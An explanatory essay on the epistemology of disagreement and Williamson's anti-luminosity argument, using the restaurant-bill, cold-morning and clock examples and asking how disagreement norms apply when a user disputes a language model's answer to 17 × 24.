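# Disagreement norms without transparency: anti-luminosity, knowledge-first epistemology and language models

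## Disagreement norms, access and the question about language models

The epistemology of disagreement is the study of what a person should believe after learning that someone else disagrees. The ancient sceptics treated disagreement as a reason to suspend judgment, and Kelly (2006), in *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, notes that it appeared in two of their standard lists of arguments, those of Aenesidemus and Agrippa. The present debate took shape in the 2000s. Much of it consists of proposals for a disagreement norm, a rule about when to keep or give up a disputed belief.

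Most of these rules depend on facts about the thinker's own position, such as how good their evidence is or how well they reasoned from it. Thinkers may not be able to tell these things. Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that for almost any condition, even one in our own minds, we cannot always know whether we are in it. In 2013 John Hawthorne and Amia Srinivasan inferred that whatever disagreement norm people follow, they cannot always know what it requires of them. A similar worry arises about language models, the programs behind chatbots, because users dispute their answers too, and it is unclear how much a model can detect about the basis for its answers.

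### The restaurant bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, gave the debate its standard example. Five friends finish dinner, add a 20 per cent tip and agree to split the total evenly. One does the sum in his head and becomes highly confident that each owes $43. Another does the same sum and becomes highly confident that each owes $45. The two have divided bills like this for years and nearly always agree. When they don't, she is right as often as he is. Tonight neither is especially tired, has drunk noticeably more wine than the other, or feels more or less sure than usual.

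Philosophers call such a pair epistemic peers on the question, meaning that both are equally likely to get it right. Peers need not match in every respect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), one may know more and the other may be less distracted, as long as the advantages cancel out.

Christensen thinks the first diner should become less confident in $43 and more confident in $45, until he gives the two figures roughly equal credence (degree of confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1). In the best-known form of this conciliatory answer, the Equal Weight View, peers split the difference between their credences. If one has credence 0.7 in a claim and the other 0.3, both should move to 0.5. They don't average the dollar figures, so neither diner has to conclude that the share is $44.

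The conciliatory answer rests on a principle that Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, calls Independence. When the first diner asks how much his friend's opinion should count, he must set aside the reasoning that led him to his own. Without a restriction like this, he could argue that because the share is $43 and she says $45, she must have made a mistake. A beginner could dismiss a roomful of experts in the same way. The diner may still discount his friend's answer on other grounds, for instance that she has been up all night.

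On steadfast views, a person may at least sometimes keep their belief when a peer disagrees. Kelly's early version held that disagreement gives no good reason to change one's original view once one has examined the evidence thoroughly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction of the argument, a person starts with some evidence. After the disagreement, their evidence also includes the facts that they judged the original evidence one way and that an equally competent person judged it the other way. Those two facts cancel out, leaving only the original evidence, so whoever read it correctly should go on believing as before.

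The weak step is the cancelling. If the person's evidence already included the fact that they, a competent judge, had reached this conclusion, losing that support leaves them with less evidence for it than before. Kelly later abandoned the argument, on the ground that two opposed and equally good opinions give some reason to suspend judgment. Other steadfast philosophers appeal to private evidence, such as an insight that one party cannot put into words for the other. Richard Feldman replies that the other party has private evidence too. If two people with equally good eyesight look out over a lawn, and one seems to see the dean standing there while the other sees nobody, each has an experience the other lacks, and it is hard to see why either should trust their own more.

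Christensen observes that even opponents of conciliation typically concede that the diner in the restaurant case should lose much of his confidence. The two camps disagree about other cases.

### Lackey's justificationist norm

One of those cases comes from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. She and a colleague, Harry, are working out how many people from their department will attend a conference. She reasons that two are going on Wednesday and two on Thursday, and since 2 + 2 = 4, four will attend. Harry replies that 2 + 2 does not equal 4. Until then, she would have considered him her peer in elementary arithmetic. Yet it seems absurd for her to suspend judgment about the sum now.

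Lackey (2008) concluded in *A justificationist view of disagreement’s epistemic significance* that how much a disagreement should change someone's confidence depends on how well justified that confidence was and what information they have about their own situation. In the restaurant case, the diner's confidence in $43 was only moderately justified, so he should revise it a lot. Someone's confidence that 2 + 2 = 4 is as well justified as confidence gets, so they should hardly revise it at all.

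The second ingredient, which Lackey calls personal information, explains why she should attribute the error to Harry. When someone denies that 2 + 2 = 4, something has gone badly wrong with one of the two parties. Lackey knows that she is not exhausted, depressed or suffering side effects from medication, but she does not know all of this about Harry. The better explanation is therefore that something is wrong with him, and she may stop treating him as a peer. This violates Independence, because her confidence that 2 + 2 = 4 is part of her reason for demoting him.

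Critics have looked for cases in which strong justification fails to protect a belief. In Christensen's example, you hold one of a million lottery tickets. I may be almost certain that it has lost, given the odds and having checked its numbers myself, but when you shout that you have won, I should not simply dismiss your claim. Besong, in *Disagreeing with Confidence*, adds a library thief. Keith sees a man he takes to be his student Tom hide a book under his coat, calls out Tom's name, and watches the man run. His colleague Terence replies that Tom has an identical twin and had said he would be thousands of miles away. Keith's confidence was well justified, and he knows more about his own state of mind than about Terence's, but it still looks dogmatic of him not to become less confident. Besong allows that the example doesn't refute a weaker version of the view, on which strong justification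 and personal information protect a belief only some of the time, but says that its defenders have yet to specify when.

A difficulty that matters more for what follows is that a believer applying Lackey's norm during an argument seems to need an estimate of how well justified they were before it began. This is easy enough to estimate if their justification was very strong or very weak, but it may not be for cases in between. Besong complains that Lackey offers no way to distinguish very high from moderately high justified confidence.

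Lackey's wording does not require believers to estimate how justified their own confidence is. In the passage that Besong quotes, the force of a disagreement depends on "the degree of justified confidence with which the belief in question is held", not on the degree the believer would assign to it. On this wording, someone who overrates their own grounds and stands firm has broken the norm while thinking they kept it. Besong also reads her as holding that confidence beyond what is justified gives no licence to stand firm. Her norm does require some information about oneself, but according to Besong the believer needs only ordinary beliefs that bear on their "cognitive wellbeing", such as the belief that they have not been drinking, and no opinion about their cognitive wellbeing as such. Readers add the demand that believers gauge their own justification because they expect a norm to be something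 a person can consult. Much of the dispute is about whether that expectation is fair.

### Triggering conditions and transparency

Most of the vocabulary used here comes from Srinivasan (2015), *Normativity without Cartesian Privilege*. She writes norms in the form "one ought to do X if and only if C", where C is the triggering condition, the state of affairs under which the obligation applies. (Norms of permission use "may" in place of "ought".) For the Equal Weight View, the condition for splitting the difference is roughly that the other person is a peer and one has no independent reason to discount their opinion. For Kelly's early view, the condition for keeping a belief is that the original evidence supports it. For Lackey, it is that one's confidence was highly justified and one has the right personal information.

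To be in a position to know something is to be able to know it by attending to the question, with no further obstacle. *Epistemic cans* quotes Williamson's description of such a fact as "unhidden", meaning that anyone who looks can see it, though the person may not have looked yet. Some cases are debatable, such as someone sitting in a study who would have to get up and look outside to learn about the weather. Disputes about self-knowledge usually concern the strict reading, on which paying attention has to be enough.

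A condition is luminous if, whenever one is in it, one is in a position to know that one is. It is transparent if one is always in a position to know whether one is in it. Transparency is the stronger property because it also covers cases in which the condition does not obtain. Srinivasan's example of a condition with neither property is her car's being parked on Main Street. The car may be there while she has only a vague memory of leaving it, or while someone has falsely told her that a thief took it, and in neither case would paying more attention put her in a position to know that it is there.

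Cartesianism, named after Descartes, is the view that states such as feeling cold or believing that it will rain are transparent to the person who has them. Bradley (2025), in *Internalism without cartesianism privilege*, reports that contemporary philosophers have widely rejected this view, and cites Williamson's book. Williamson's argument against luminosity is, in brief, that people cannot reliably tell a case in which they barely feel cold from one in which they just fail to.

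Rejecting Cartesianism is compatible with a good deal of self-knowledge. Srinivasan calls a condition contextually transparent when one can know, in a given situation, whether it obtains. On most days she knows where her car is, and a person in a snowstorm knows that they feel cold. The rejected claim is only that some conditions are transparent in every situation.

A norm is transparent if a competent follower can always know which of the available responses conform to it. Srinivasan calls such norms lucid, and Williamson calls them "perfectly operationalizable", as reported in *Disagreement and epistemic improvement* (Broncano-Berrocal and Simion 2021). *Disagreement and epistemic improvement* gives a speed limit of 50 km/h as an example of a norm that is not transparent. The limit still applies to a driver with a broken speedometer, who may have no way of knowing whether they are keeping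 to it.

None of the disagreement norms above seems transparent at first. The diner's friend may have slept badly without showing it. Kelly's believer may have misread the evidence, in which case the misreading will seem correct to them. Whether Lackey's norm is transparent depends on what justification is, which epistemologists disagree about.

### Access or reliability

Access internalists hold that whatever justifies a belief must be available to the believer. On their view, justification depends on a person's mental states, and a person can always tell which of these states they are in. Some internalists accept the first of these claims but not the second. Externalists deny that justification must be available to the believer. According to reliabilism, the most familiar externalist theory, a belief is justified only if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can check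 this.

Someone might have a knack for mental arithmetic but never have compared their answers with a calculator's. Numbers come to mind, and they are nearly always right. A reliabilist can count this person's beliefs as justified. An access internalist will probably say that the person has very little to go on if all they can cite is that a number came to mind.

The choice affects what Lackey's norm requires. If justification is a matter of reliability, the believer may be unable to tell whether the norm's triggering condition obtains, as with the position of the parked car. On the access internalist's account, the believer should always be able to find this out by reflecting. Srinivasan suggests that this is a large part of internalism's appeal, because only norms tied to transparent states seem able to meet certain basic demands, such as guiding action. If no states are transparent, internalist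 norms lose this advantage, and one would not always be in a position to know even whether a belief is probable on one's own evidence.

### Knowledge first

Williamson's attack on transparency is part of a larger programme, knowledge-first epistemology. It reverses the traditional order of explanation, which starts with belief, evidence and justification and tries to build knowledge out of them. Smithies's *Mentalism and Epistemic Transparency* gives the central example, Williamson's claim that a person's evidence is the total content of what they know. The obvious objection is that people can always tell what their evidence is but cannot always tell what they know, since someone under an illusion may think they see something that is not there. Williamson answers that people cannot always tell what their evidence is either, so the objection gives no reason to deny that evidence consists of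 knowledge.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* describes knowledge norms as having the form "one must do X only if one knows", where X may be asserting, acting or believing. The knowledge norm of belief, on which a belief is permissible only if it amounts to knowledge, fits naturally with this picture. It is demanding, because a careful person whose excellent evidence happens to mislead them violates it and may have no way of finding out. Hawthorne and Srinivasan applied the same standard to disagreement in their Knowledge Disagreement Norm, which favours whichever side would leave one with knowledge.

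### An exchange about 17 × 24

A user asks a language model for 17 × 24, and the model answers 408. The user insists that the answer is 418. The model is right, since 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and their sum is 408. But a slip in the tens column could produce 418, and a model could have made that slip as easily as a person. Should the model keep its answer or withdraw it?

The norms already described apply with little adjustment. Under a conciliatory norm, how the model should respond depends on whether the user is a peer. The model has no shared track record with the user to go by, and may have no information about the user's arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that such unknown cases call for the same response as disagreement between peers, which would mean giving 418 serious weight, at least until someone checks the sum. On Kelly's early view, the model should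 keep 408 if its grounds supported that answer. On Lackey's, its response should depend on how well justified the answer was before the user objected.

All three need some account of the model's grounds. The model might have retrieved the product from patterns in its training data, worked through the steps, or produced a number that merely resembles the answers to similar questions. It prints "408" in each case, but the chance that this is right varies. The exchange requires only an answer that the model can keep or withdraw and a more or less reliable process behind that answer, so it does not depend on the further puzzle of whether the model has beliefs in the philosophers' sense.

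If the model cannot tell how good its grounds are, one could say it is worse off than a person, who usually knows whether they did a sum carefully or guessed. One could also say it is in the same position as everyone else, because if Williamson is right, nobody can always tell how good their grounds are.

The two replies are compatible. The second is about whether one can always know one's own states, while the first is about how often and in which situations one can. A person might lack transparency and still have plenty of contextual transparency, while a model might have much less of this knowledge and far fewer occasions for it. People and models might also differ in how they get the knowledge. The diner can tell that he rushed the sum, but a friend across the table who sees only the figure he wrote down cannot. Philosophers call this privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states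 that an outside observer with the same public evidence lacks. If a user who reads the transcript can judge the reliability of "408" as well as the model can, then the model has no privileged access to its grounds, whatever the truth about luminosity.

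## Williamson's argument that almost no condition is luminous

Williamson argues against luminosity using the example of feeling cold, which he chose because it seems hard to feel cold without noticing. If someone can feel cold without being able to know it, then subtler conditions, such as being highly justified in thinking that each diner owes $43, are unlikely to be luminous either.

Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, traces the argument to his 1992 article *Inexact Knowledge*, on the limits of perception. There he argued that someone can know something without being in a position to know that they know it. He later noticed that the reasoning applied to a much wider range of conditions. Williamson (1996) published the general version as *Cognitive Homelessness*, and it became chapter 4 of *Knowledge and Its Limits* in 2000. The 1996 title refers to the conclusion that nobody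 has a home ground, even in their own mind, where they are guaranteed to know the facts.

### One cold morning

A woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing cold. She warms up very slowly, and by noon she feels hot. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold. At dawn she is sure that she does, but her confidence gradually falls, and by noon she is sure that she doesn't.

If dawn is at six o'clock, there are 21.6 million milliseconds between dawn and noon, and the change in how she feels from one to the next is far too small for her to notice.

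She is paying attention all the time, so if she is in a position to know that she feels cold, she knows it.

Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, sets out the argument as four claims that cannot all be true:

- Luminosity: if she feels cold at a given millisecond, she knows at that millisecond that she feels cold.
- Margin for error: if she knows at a given millisecond that she feels cold, she still feels cold at the next one.
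- Dawn: she feels cold at the first millisecond.
- Noon: she does not feel cold at the last.

She feels cold at dawn. If feeling cold is luminous, she knows that she feels cold, and by the margin for error she still feels cold one millisecond later. The same two steps imply that she feels cold at the next millisecond, and so on. After 21.6 million rounds, they imply that she feels cold at noon, which contradicts the fourth claim.

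The claims about dawn and noon are part of the story, so we have to give up either luminosity or the margin for error. Williamson gives up luminosity. It follows that at some point in the morning the woman feels cold but is not in a position to know it, though she is trying as hard as she can.

In *Luminosity Regained*, Berker considers the worry that nobody can make up their mind in a millisecond and shows how to avoid it. The argument can use intervals long enough for her to reach a verdict, with her feelings constant within each interval and changing slightly from one to the next. The process then takes longer than a morning, but the derivation is the same.

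The reasoning looks like a sorites, the puzzle in which removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so a single grain must be a heap too. The claim "if she feels cold at one millisecond, she feels cold at the next" would be a sorites premise, since it implies on its own that if she feels cold at dawn, she still feels cold at noon. The margin for error is weaker. As Weatherson (2004) explains in *Luminous Margins*, it implies only that if she knows she feels cold at one millisecond, she feels cold at the next. Taking another step requires luminosity, to get from her feeling cold to her knowing that she does. Weatherson adds that avoiding paradox is not a sufficient reason to accept a premise, so the margin for error needs support of its own.

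### Safety from error

Williamson finds this support in safety, the requirement that a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. Srinivasan illustrates it with a window. You look out, see what seems to be rain, and correctly believe that it is raining. But a prankster has put a screen outside the window that projects an image of rain. You don't know that it is raining, because if the rain had just stopped, you would still believe it was raining.

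In her formulation, a person knows that a condition obtains only if it obtains in every sufficiently similar case in which they believe it does. The same requirement explains why lucky guesses are not knowledge. In one of Berker's examples, someone decides out of sheer pessimism that their lottery ticket has lost, and they are right. They did not know it, because the balls could have bounced slightly differently and made the ticket win, and they would still have believed it had lost.

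The similar cases must involve a similar way of forming the belief. If you can see that a leaf is green, it does not matter that someone might have lied to you about its colour over the telephone. The definition also requires the belief to be true in those cases, which is more than requiring it not to be false. Srinivasan discusses an example of Jonathan Vogel's in which an urn holds some perfectly red chips and some borderline red ones. You believe that the next chip drawn will be red, and it is perfectly red. You could not have known that it would be red, even if calling a borderline chip red would have been neither true nor false.

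Philosophers who accept safety disagree about how similar a case must be to count as close. 3:16 AM's *A Landscape of Tensions*, a summary of Hawthorne's survey, lists several proposals and their problems. One proposal counts a case as close if it had a real chance of happening. Beliefs about the past are then trivially safe, because the past no longer has any chance of being different, while most beliefs about the future are unsafe, because there is nearly always some small chance of error. Williamson holds that judgments about which cases are similar enough depend partly on judgments about which cases are knowledge, and he offers no independent measure of similarity.

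This makes safety hard to test, since a defender can answer an apparent counterexample by denying that the cases are close. Some philosophers reject the requirement altogether. But the argument about the cold morning needs a weaker assumption about similarity than most applications of safety do. It requires only that two cases a millisecond apart, with almost exactly the same sensations and the same kind of attention to them, are similar enough.

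### The gap between safety and the margin for error

Even with that assumption, safety does not yield the margin for error. Safety rules out similar cases in which the woman falsely believes that she feels cold, but it doesn't restrict similar cases in which she has no such belief. Suppose her belief that she feels cold happens to end at the same millisecond as the feeling. At the last cold millisecond she truly believes that she feels cold, and at the next she neither feels cold nor believes that she does. She has had no false belief all morning, so as far as those two moments go, her belief at the last cold millisecond could be knowledge, in which case the margin for error would be false.

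One could close the gap by strengthening safety so that knowledge requires truth in every similar case, even where the person doesn't hold the belief, but this requirement is implausible. In Berker's example, someone looks at a leaf on a tree and believes that they are seeing a green leaf. The leaf could easily have been brown or already fallen. The person would not then have believed that they were seeing a green leaf, so these possibilities are no reason to deny that they know it now.

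Another way is to add the premise that whenever the woman believes at one millisecond that she feels cold, she believes it at the next. Together with safety, this implies the margin for error. But it is a sorites premise. Since she believes at dawn that she feels cold, it implies that she still believes it at noon, when in the story she believes the opposite.

Srinivasan repairs the argument with a weaker premise, that someone who believes a thing in one case has some disposition to believe it in any very similar case. For example, if you look at a jar of 1,000 marbles and, without knowing the number, come to believe that it holds a lot, you will be disposed to believe the same of a jar of 999 seen from the same distance and in the same light. You have this disposition even if you don't form the belief on that occasion, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking.

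The margin for error now follows. Suppose the woman knows at a certain millisecond that she feels cold. Then she believes it, and because the next millisecond is a very similar case, she has some disposition to believe it then too. Even if this disposition has no effect on the actual morning, there is a very similar possible morning on which it does, where she has exactly the sensations she actually has at that next millisecond and believes that she feels cold. Because she knows at the earlier millisecond, safety requires this belief to be true. So anyone with exactly those sensations feels cold, including the woman at the next millisecond of the actual morning.

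This is why luminosity fails even if the woman's belief ended exactly when the feeling did. The belief could easily have gone on a little longer.

Srinivasan acknowledges that someone can be disposed to believe something without there being a similar case in which they do believe it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone who knows the lines are equal may still be disposed to believe that they differ, but the disposition is so well suppressed that there is no similar case in which the person believes it. Srinivasan sets such cases aside as unusual. The woman on the cold morning has no comparable knowledge to suppress her belief that she feels cold as the feeling ends.

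Williamson's own defence appeals to people's limited powers of discrimination, since nobody can reliably tell apart two sensations that differ so slightly. Srinivasan thinks some of his formulations come close to restating the conclusion. Telling two things apart is also different from classifying them. A person may hear that French and German sound different without being in a position to know which is French. Srinivasan's premise about dispositions, an empirical claim about how people form beliefs, avoids both problems.

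Luminists can still resist by holding that at the first millisecond when the woman does not feel cold, she has no disposition at all to believe that she does, or by denying that cases one millisecond apart are very similar. Srinivasan finds both replies perverse. The first is more attractive to philosophers who think that one cannot feel cold without believing that one does, or believe it without feeling cold. Against them, she uses a version of safety that also covers degrees of confidence.

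### At exactly 100 units

Srinivasan removes the vagueness of "feels cold", which readers often suspect the argument exploits. She stipulates that sensations of cold come in units, and that a person feels cold if and only if they have at least 100 units. The woman has exactly 100. Hers is a liminal case, because she feels cold but would not with very slightly less of the sensation.

If she doesn't believe that she feels cold, she doesn't know it, since knowing something involves believing it. If she does believe it, she would be disposed to believe the same thing at 99.99 units, where the belief would be false. Her belief at 100 units is therefore unsafe, so it isn't knowledge. Either way, she feels cold and doesn't know it, even though the boundary is perfectly sharp.

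Some invented figures illustrate how large the effect might be. Suppose the sensation falls evenly from 200 units at dawn to 0 at noon, and her dispositions are coarse enough that whatever she believes at one level, she could easily have believed at any level up to 2 units away. She can then know that she feels cold only at 102 units or more, because below that she could easily have held the same belief at a level under 100, where she does not feel cold. Her sensation takes 3.6 minutes to fall from 102 units to 100, and during that time she feels cold without being in a position to know it.

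There is a similar stretch on the other side of the boundary. Between 100 units and 98 she does not feel cold, but she is not in a position to know that she doesn't, because she could easily have believed the same thing at 100 or just above. Feeling cold is therefore not transparent in either direction.

The derivation needs a far smaller margin. On these figures, a millisecond lowers the sensation by about a hundred-thousandth of a unit, and a margin of that size is enough to produce a contradiction by noon.

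### Pain, belief and evidence

The argument applies to conditions other than feeling cold. It needs a series of cases that leads from one where the condition obtains to one where it doesn't, in steps too small to change what the person is disposed to believe. Berker gives several examples. An agonising pain subsides until it is gone. Someone's eyesight blurs until it no longer appears to them that there is a computer on the desk. Two words that a speaker uses as synonyms gradually come to differ, first in tone and then in application.

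Believing is not luminous either. A man believes that his friend will come to the party, but his conviction fades during the evening, and by midnight he no longer believes it. Suppose that believing something takes a certain amount of conviction, and that at some point he has only just enough. If he thinks at that point that he still believes she will come, he would also be disposed to think so with very slightly less conviction, when he would no longer believe it. So he believes that she will come without being in a position to know that he believes it.

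The same goes for having a piece of evidence. Suppose someone reads a street sign, walks slowly backwards until the letters are illegible, and by then has forgotten what it said. At the start their evidence includes the fact that the sign reads "Mill Lane", and at the end it doesn't. On Williamson's theory this is because they no longer know that fact. The argument still applies if evidence consists only of how things look, which a critic might say people can always tell, because how the sign looks also changes gradually.

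Berker considers whether an internalist about rationality could concede that people cannot always tell what is rational in one sense of the word, and reserve a second sense for what they can always tell. If Williamson's argument is sound, this response fails, because a person can also change gradually from rational to irrational in the second sense. Williamson concludes that no non-trivial norm meets the internalist's demand for access, which he says makes externalism "the only game in town".

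### Knowing without being able to know that one knows

The KK principle (K for "knows") is the claim that knowing is luminous, meaning that anyone who knows something is in a position to know that they know it. The principle has had many supporters, and it matters for disagreement because someone who knows that the product is 408 might expect to be able to tell that they know it.

The argument also applies to knowing that one feels cold, since on the cold morning this condition too holds at dawn and no longer holds at noon. With the invented figures, the woman knows that she feels cold at 102 units or more. If the margin for knowing that she knows is also 2 units, she knows that she knows only at 104 or more. At 103 she knows that she feels cold but is not in a position to know that she knows. Each further layer requires another 2 units, so she knows that she knows that she knows only at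 106 or more.

Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, gives a smaller model in which a pointer is at the left, in the middle or at the right. If it is at either end, you can tell that it is not at the other end. If it is in the middle, you can't rule out any position. So when the pointer is at the left, you know that it isn't at the right. But for all you know it is in the middle, and if it were, you would not know this. You therefore know something without being in a position to know that you know it.

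In the formal version, one situation is possible from another if it is compatible with everything the person knows in that other situation. The middle situation is possible from the left one, and the right from the middle, but the right is not possible from the left, so the relation is non-transitive. Williamson proves that the KK principle fails in a model of this kind exactly when the relation is non-transitive.

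Williamson argues from limited discrimination to a margin for error, and from the margin for error to the failure of KK. He warns against inferring that failure directly from the fact that looking alike is non-transitive. In a long enough row of rods, each may look the same length as its neighbours although the first is visibly shorter than the last. If one rod is indistinguishable from another, the second is indistinguishable from the first, but what is possible for all one knows need not be symmetric in this way. A person who is hallucinating may be unable to rule out that everything is normal, while a person in normal circumstances can, on his view, know that they are not in the hallucinator's situation.

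*Very Improbable Knowing* also asks how unlikely it can be, on a person's own evidence, that they know something they do know. Williamson again counts what a person knows as their evidence, and he treats all the positions as equally likely beforehand. When the pointer is at the left, two positions remain open, and only one of them is a position where the person knows that the pointer isn't at the right. So the probability, on their evidence, that they know this is one half.

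His main example makes the probability much lower. You look from a distance at an unmarked clock face with a single hand. The hand points to 4:00, and your eyesight lets you know its position to within five minutes either way, so the most you know is that it is between 3:55 and 4:05. If the hand had been at 4:01, the most you could have known is that it was between 3:56 and 4:06. You could not have ruled out 4:06, so you would not have known that it was between 3:55 and 4:05. The same is true of every other position except 4:00. To know that you know the range, you would therefore have to know that the hand is at exactly 4:00, and your eyesight isn't good enough for that.

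If the hand can stop only at whole minutes, your evidence leaves eleven positions open, and you know the range in just one of them, so the probability that you know it is 1/11. If the hand can stop at every second, the probability is 1/601. In general, with a margin of h steps on each side, it is 1/(2h + 1), which approaches zero as the steps become finer. So you can know something even when your own evidence makes it almost certain that you don't.

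A stricter standard for knowledge doesn't help, because it widens the margin and lowers the probability further, until the margin covers the whole dial and you learn nothing by looking. A better objection is that the model treats the width of the margin as given, whereas people are rarely certain how wide their own margin is. Williamson accepts this and argues informally for a weaker result. If the margin is as likely to be wider than its actual width as narrower, the probability that you know the range is still at most one half.

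Williamson extends the reasoning to rational belief, which need not be true. It can be rational to believe something even when one's evidence makes it almost certain that believing it is not rational. This matters for a norm like Lackey's, because replacing knowledge with justification in a norm's triggering condition does not guarantee that people can tell whether the condition is met.

### Trivial conditions and distant boundaries

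Some conditions escape the argument. Everyone always satisfies the condition of existing, so no series of cases leads a person from existing to not existing while they consider whether they exist. An impossible condition is trivially luminous because nobody is ever in it, and so nobody is ever in it without being able to know that they are. Srinivasan also mentions conditions that always obtain if they ever do. The argument from gradual change does not apply to these, though Williamson sketches another argument that might. He allows that a few luminous conditions may exist but calls them "curiosities".

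Srinivasan's version of the argument is also limited to creatures like us. Feeling cold would be luminous for a being whose confidence that it feels cold drops abruptly at the exact point where the feeling ends, and would do so in every similar case. She accepts that such beings are possible, but denies that their possibility tells us much about ourselves. Physical systems rarely change in jumps like this, as Berker himself notes. Still, a premise about human dispositions has to be checked again before anyone applies it to something built differently, such as a language model.

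A more important limit is that the argument doesn't show how much ignorance there is. Weatherson observes that its counterexamples to luminosity are always borderline cases. At dawn, with 200 units of cold, the woman knows perfectly well how she feels. On the invented figures, there are only 7.2 minutes in the six-hour morning, or 2 per cent of it, when she can't tell whether she feels cold. The real proportion could be much larger or much smaller. Even one millisecond of being unable to tell would refute luminosity, though it would make no practical difference to anyone.

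The practical importance of the argument therefore depends on how coarse people's dispositions are and how often they are near a boundary. Lackey's justification for believing that 2 + 2 = 4 is far from the line between strong and weak, and Williamson's argument does not rule out her knowing that it is strong. But if a norm requires the diner to stand firm above a certain level of justification and give way below it, he may well be too close to the line to know which side he is on.

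## The case for luminosity

Luminists hold that whenever the woman feels cold during the morning, she can know it. Most of them attack the margin for error, the premise that if she knows at one millisecond that she feels cold, she still feels cold at the next. Berker grants that many people find this premise plausible at first, but they also find it plausible that a person who feels cold can tell. Since the two claims conflict, a luminist may keep the second and reject the first. Luminists argue that the margin for error has no better support than intuitions about tiny steps, which are poor evidence because most people are also inclined to agree that one hair can't make the difference between being bald and not being bald.

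### The charge of a disguised sorites

Wong (2008), in *What Williamson's anti-luminosity argument really is*, derives the margin for error from two simpler claims: that anyone who knows that they feel cold does feel cold, and that anyone who feels cold at one millisecond feels cold at the next. The first is true because people can know only what is true, but the second is a sorites premise. Wong concludes that we should reject the margin for error and keep luminosity.

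Srinivasan replies that the premise can be derived in other ways. A true claim can follow from a false one, as "Paris is in Europe" follows from "Paris is in Germany". Wong's version also leaves out safety, which is Williamson's own ground for the premise. Berker mentions a test that Williamson accepts, which is to make the vague words precise. The claim about one hair becomes obviously false once we fix the number of hairs that counts as bald. But Srinivasan's argument still works with a sharp boundary, as her 100-unit example showed.

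Berker has a subtler objection to the idea that, in some similar possible case, the woman has the next millisecond's sensations and still believes that she feels cold. Repeating this reasoning from case to case eventually implies that there could be a person who feels as though she were at the centre of the sun and believes that she feels cold. Berker seriously doubts that there could be such a person.

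Srinivasan thinks such a person could exist. After so many steps, this person need not resemble the woman on the cold morning. She might have undergone prolonged psychological priming, or she might hold a philosophical theory that makes her distrust her own impressions. Smith, in *Is ~K~KP a Luminous Condition?*, also calls the case farfetched but sees no compelling reason to think it impossible.

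Vanrie (2020) argues in *Some Problems with the Anti‐Luminosity‐Argument* that even Srinivasan's version fails, because the argument from outright belief tacitly assumes that similarity is transitive. The assumption might enter, for example, in the move from the woman's disposition to a possible false belief. Her disposition at the next millisecond suggests that she believes falsely in a case similar to that millisecond, whereas safety concerns cases similar to the one before. A defender can answer that two very short steps still lead to a similar case, even if a million would not, but has to rely on judgment to say so.

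### How much safety knowledge requires

Jonathan Vogel accepts a safety requirement but thinks Williamson's is too strong. In his example, a baseball umpire is right about every pitch that a television replay can settle, however close it is. The umpire occasionally calls a "ball" (a pitch outside the strike zone) when even the replay can't settle the matter. Vogel's intuition is that the umpire knows in all the clear cases, although he could easily have made the same call about an unclear pitch. If so, a belief can be knowledge even if some similar beliefs that could easily have been formed are neither true nor false, as long as none of them is false.

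This would help luminists if there were a stretch of the morning when it is neither true nor false that the woman feels cold. At the last moment when she definitely feels cold, she could easily have held the same belief slightly later, but that belief would not have been false then.

Srinivasan doubts that the umpire knows in every clear case. She sympathises with a pitcher who complains that the umpire wrongly called a pitch a ball, even if nobody could blame the umpire. She also imagines someone on a hallucinogenic drug who sees a real tollbooth and thinks, "That's a tollbooth." They could easily have hallucinated one instead, in which case "that" would have referred to nothing and the thought would arguably have been neither true nor false. Vogel's condition allows this person to know that they are looking at a tollbooth, which seems wrong.

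Even if Vogel is right, the unclear zone has to be wide enough. Suppose, as before, that the woman could easily have held the same belief at any level of sensation within 2 units of the actual one. If the unclear zone runs from 100 units down to 97, none of the beliefs she could easily have held is false. If it stops at 99, some of them are false, and she still doesn't know at 100 that she feels cold. If the boundary is sharp, there is no unclear zone, and Vogel's condition is no weaker than Williamson's.

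Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh (2004) reject the safety requirement altogether. Counterexamples to it describe two very similar cases, one in which a person knows something and another in which they falsely believe it. Weatherson discusses a case that shows why someone might want to drop safety. You see a leopard at some distance, and your eyes are working normally. But there are cheetahs nearby with a rare mutation that makes them look like leopards, and if you had seen one, you would have mistaken it for a leopard. Safety implies that you don't know you are seeing a leopard, which can look like a concession to scepticism about perception. Weatherson does not find this worry compelling, because most of what we see has no such lookalikes nearby.

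Berker rejects these counterexamples too, although he would benefit if they worked. He says that in each pair, it is unclear either that the person in the first case has knowledge or that the two cases are similar enough.

Rejecting the safety requirement on knowledge would also help luminists less than it seems. Barz's *Luminosity Guaranteed* restates Williamson's argument without any premise about what knowledge requires. Its conclusion is then that someone can feel cold, attend to the feeling as carefully as possible, believe that they feel cold, and still not believe it safely. That would still be a problem for anyone who thinks that careful beliefs about one's own feelings are immune to luck.

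### A feeling and a belief that end together

A more serious objection is that the woman's belief that she feels cold may be unable to outlast the feeling. Berker considers the principle that if someone has done everything they can to decide whether they feel cold, they believe they feel cold only if they do. Philosophers call this kind of connection constitutive, meaning that it comes from the nature of the feeling or the belief and does not depend on one being good evidence for the other. If the principle is true, the woman cannot have done everything she can to decide and still believe she feels cold when she no longer does. Srinivasan accepts that her argument from dispositions to believe would then fail.

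Berker contrasts this with judging the temperature outside. Someone might stop believing that the air is below a certain temperature just as it reaches that temperature. That would be a fluke, since people's sense of air temperature is inexact, and they could easily have believed it a little longer. If people learned about their feelings through a kind of inner perception, we should expect the same inexactness. But few luminists accept this picture. They think it is no accident that careful beliefs about one's feelings match the feelings, so anyone who assumes that such beliefs can fail to match is already assuming that these luminists are wrong.

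Berker supports the tie between experience and belief with an example from Ernest Sosa, in which demons give someone experiences wildly at odds with their beliefs. The person believes they have a splitting headache but feels no pain, and believes there is a black lump of coal in front of them while they seem to see a white snowball. Berker thinks such a person is impossible, so there must be some tie. He admits that this doesn't show the tie is tight enough to protect luminosity.

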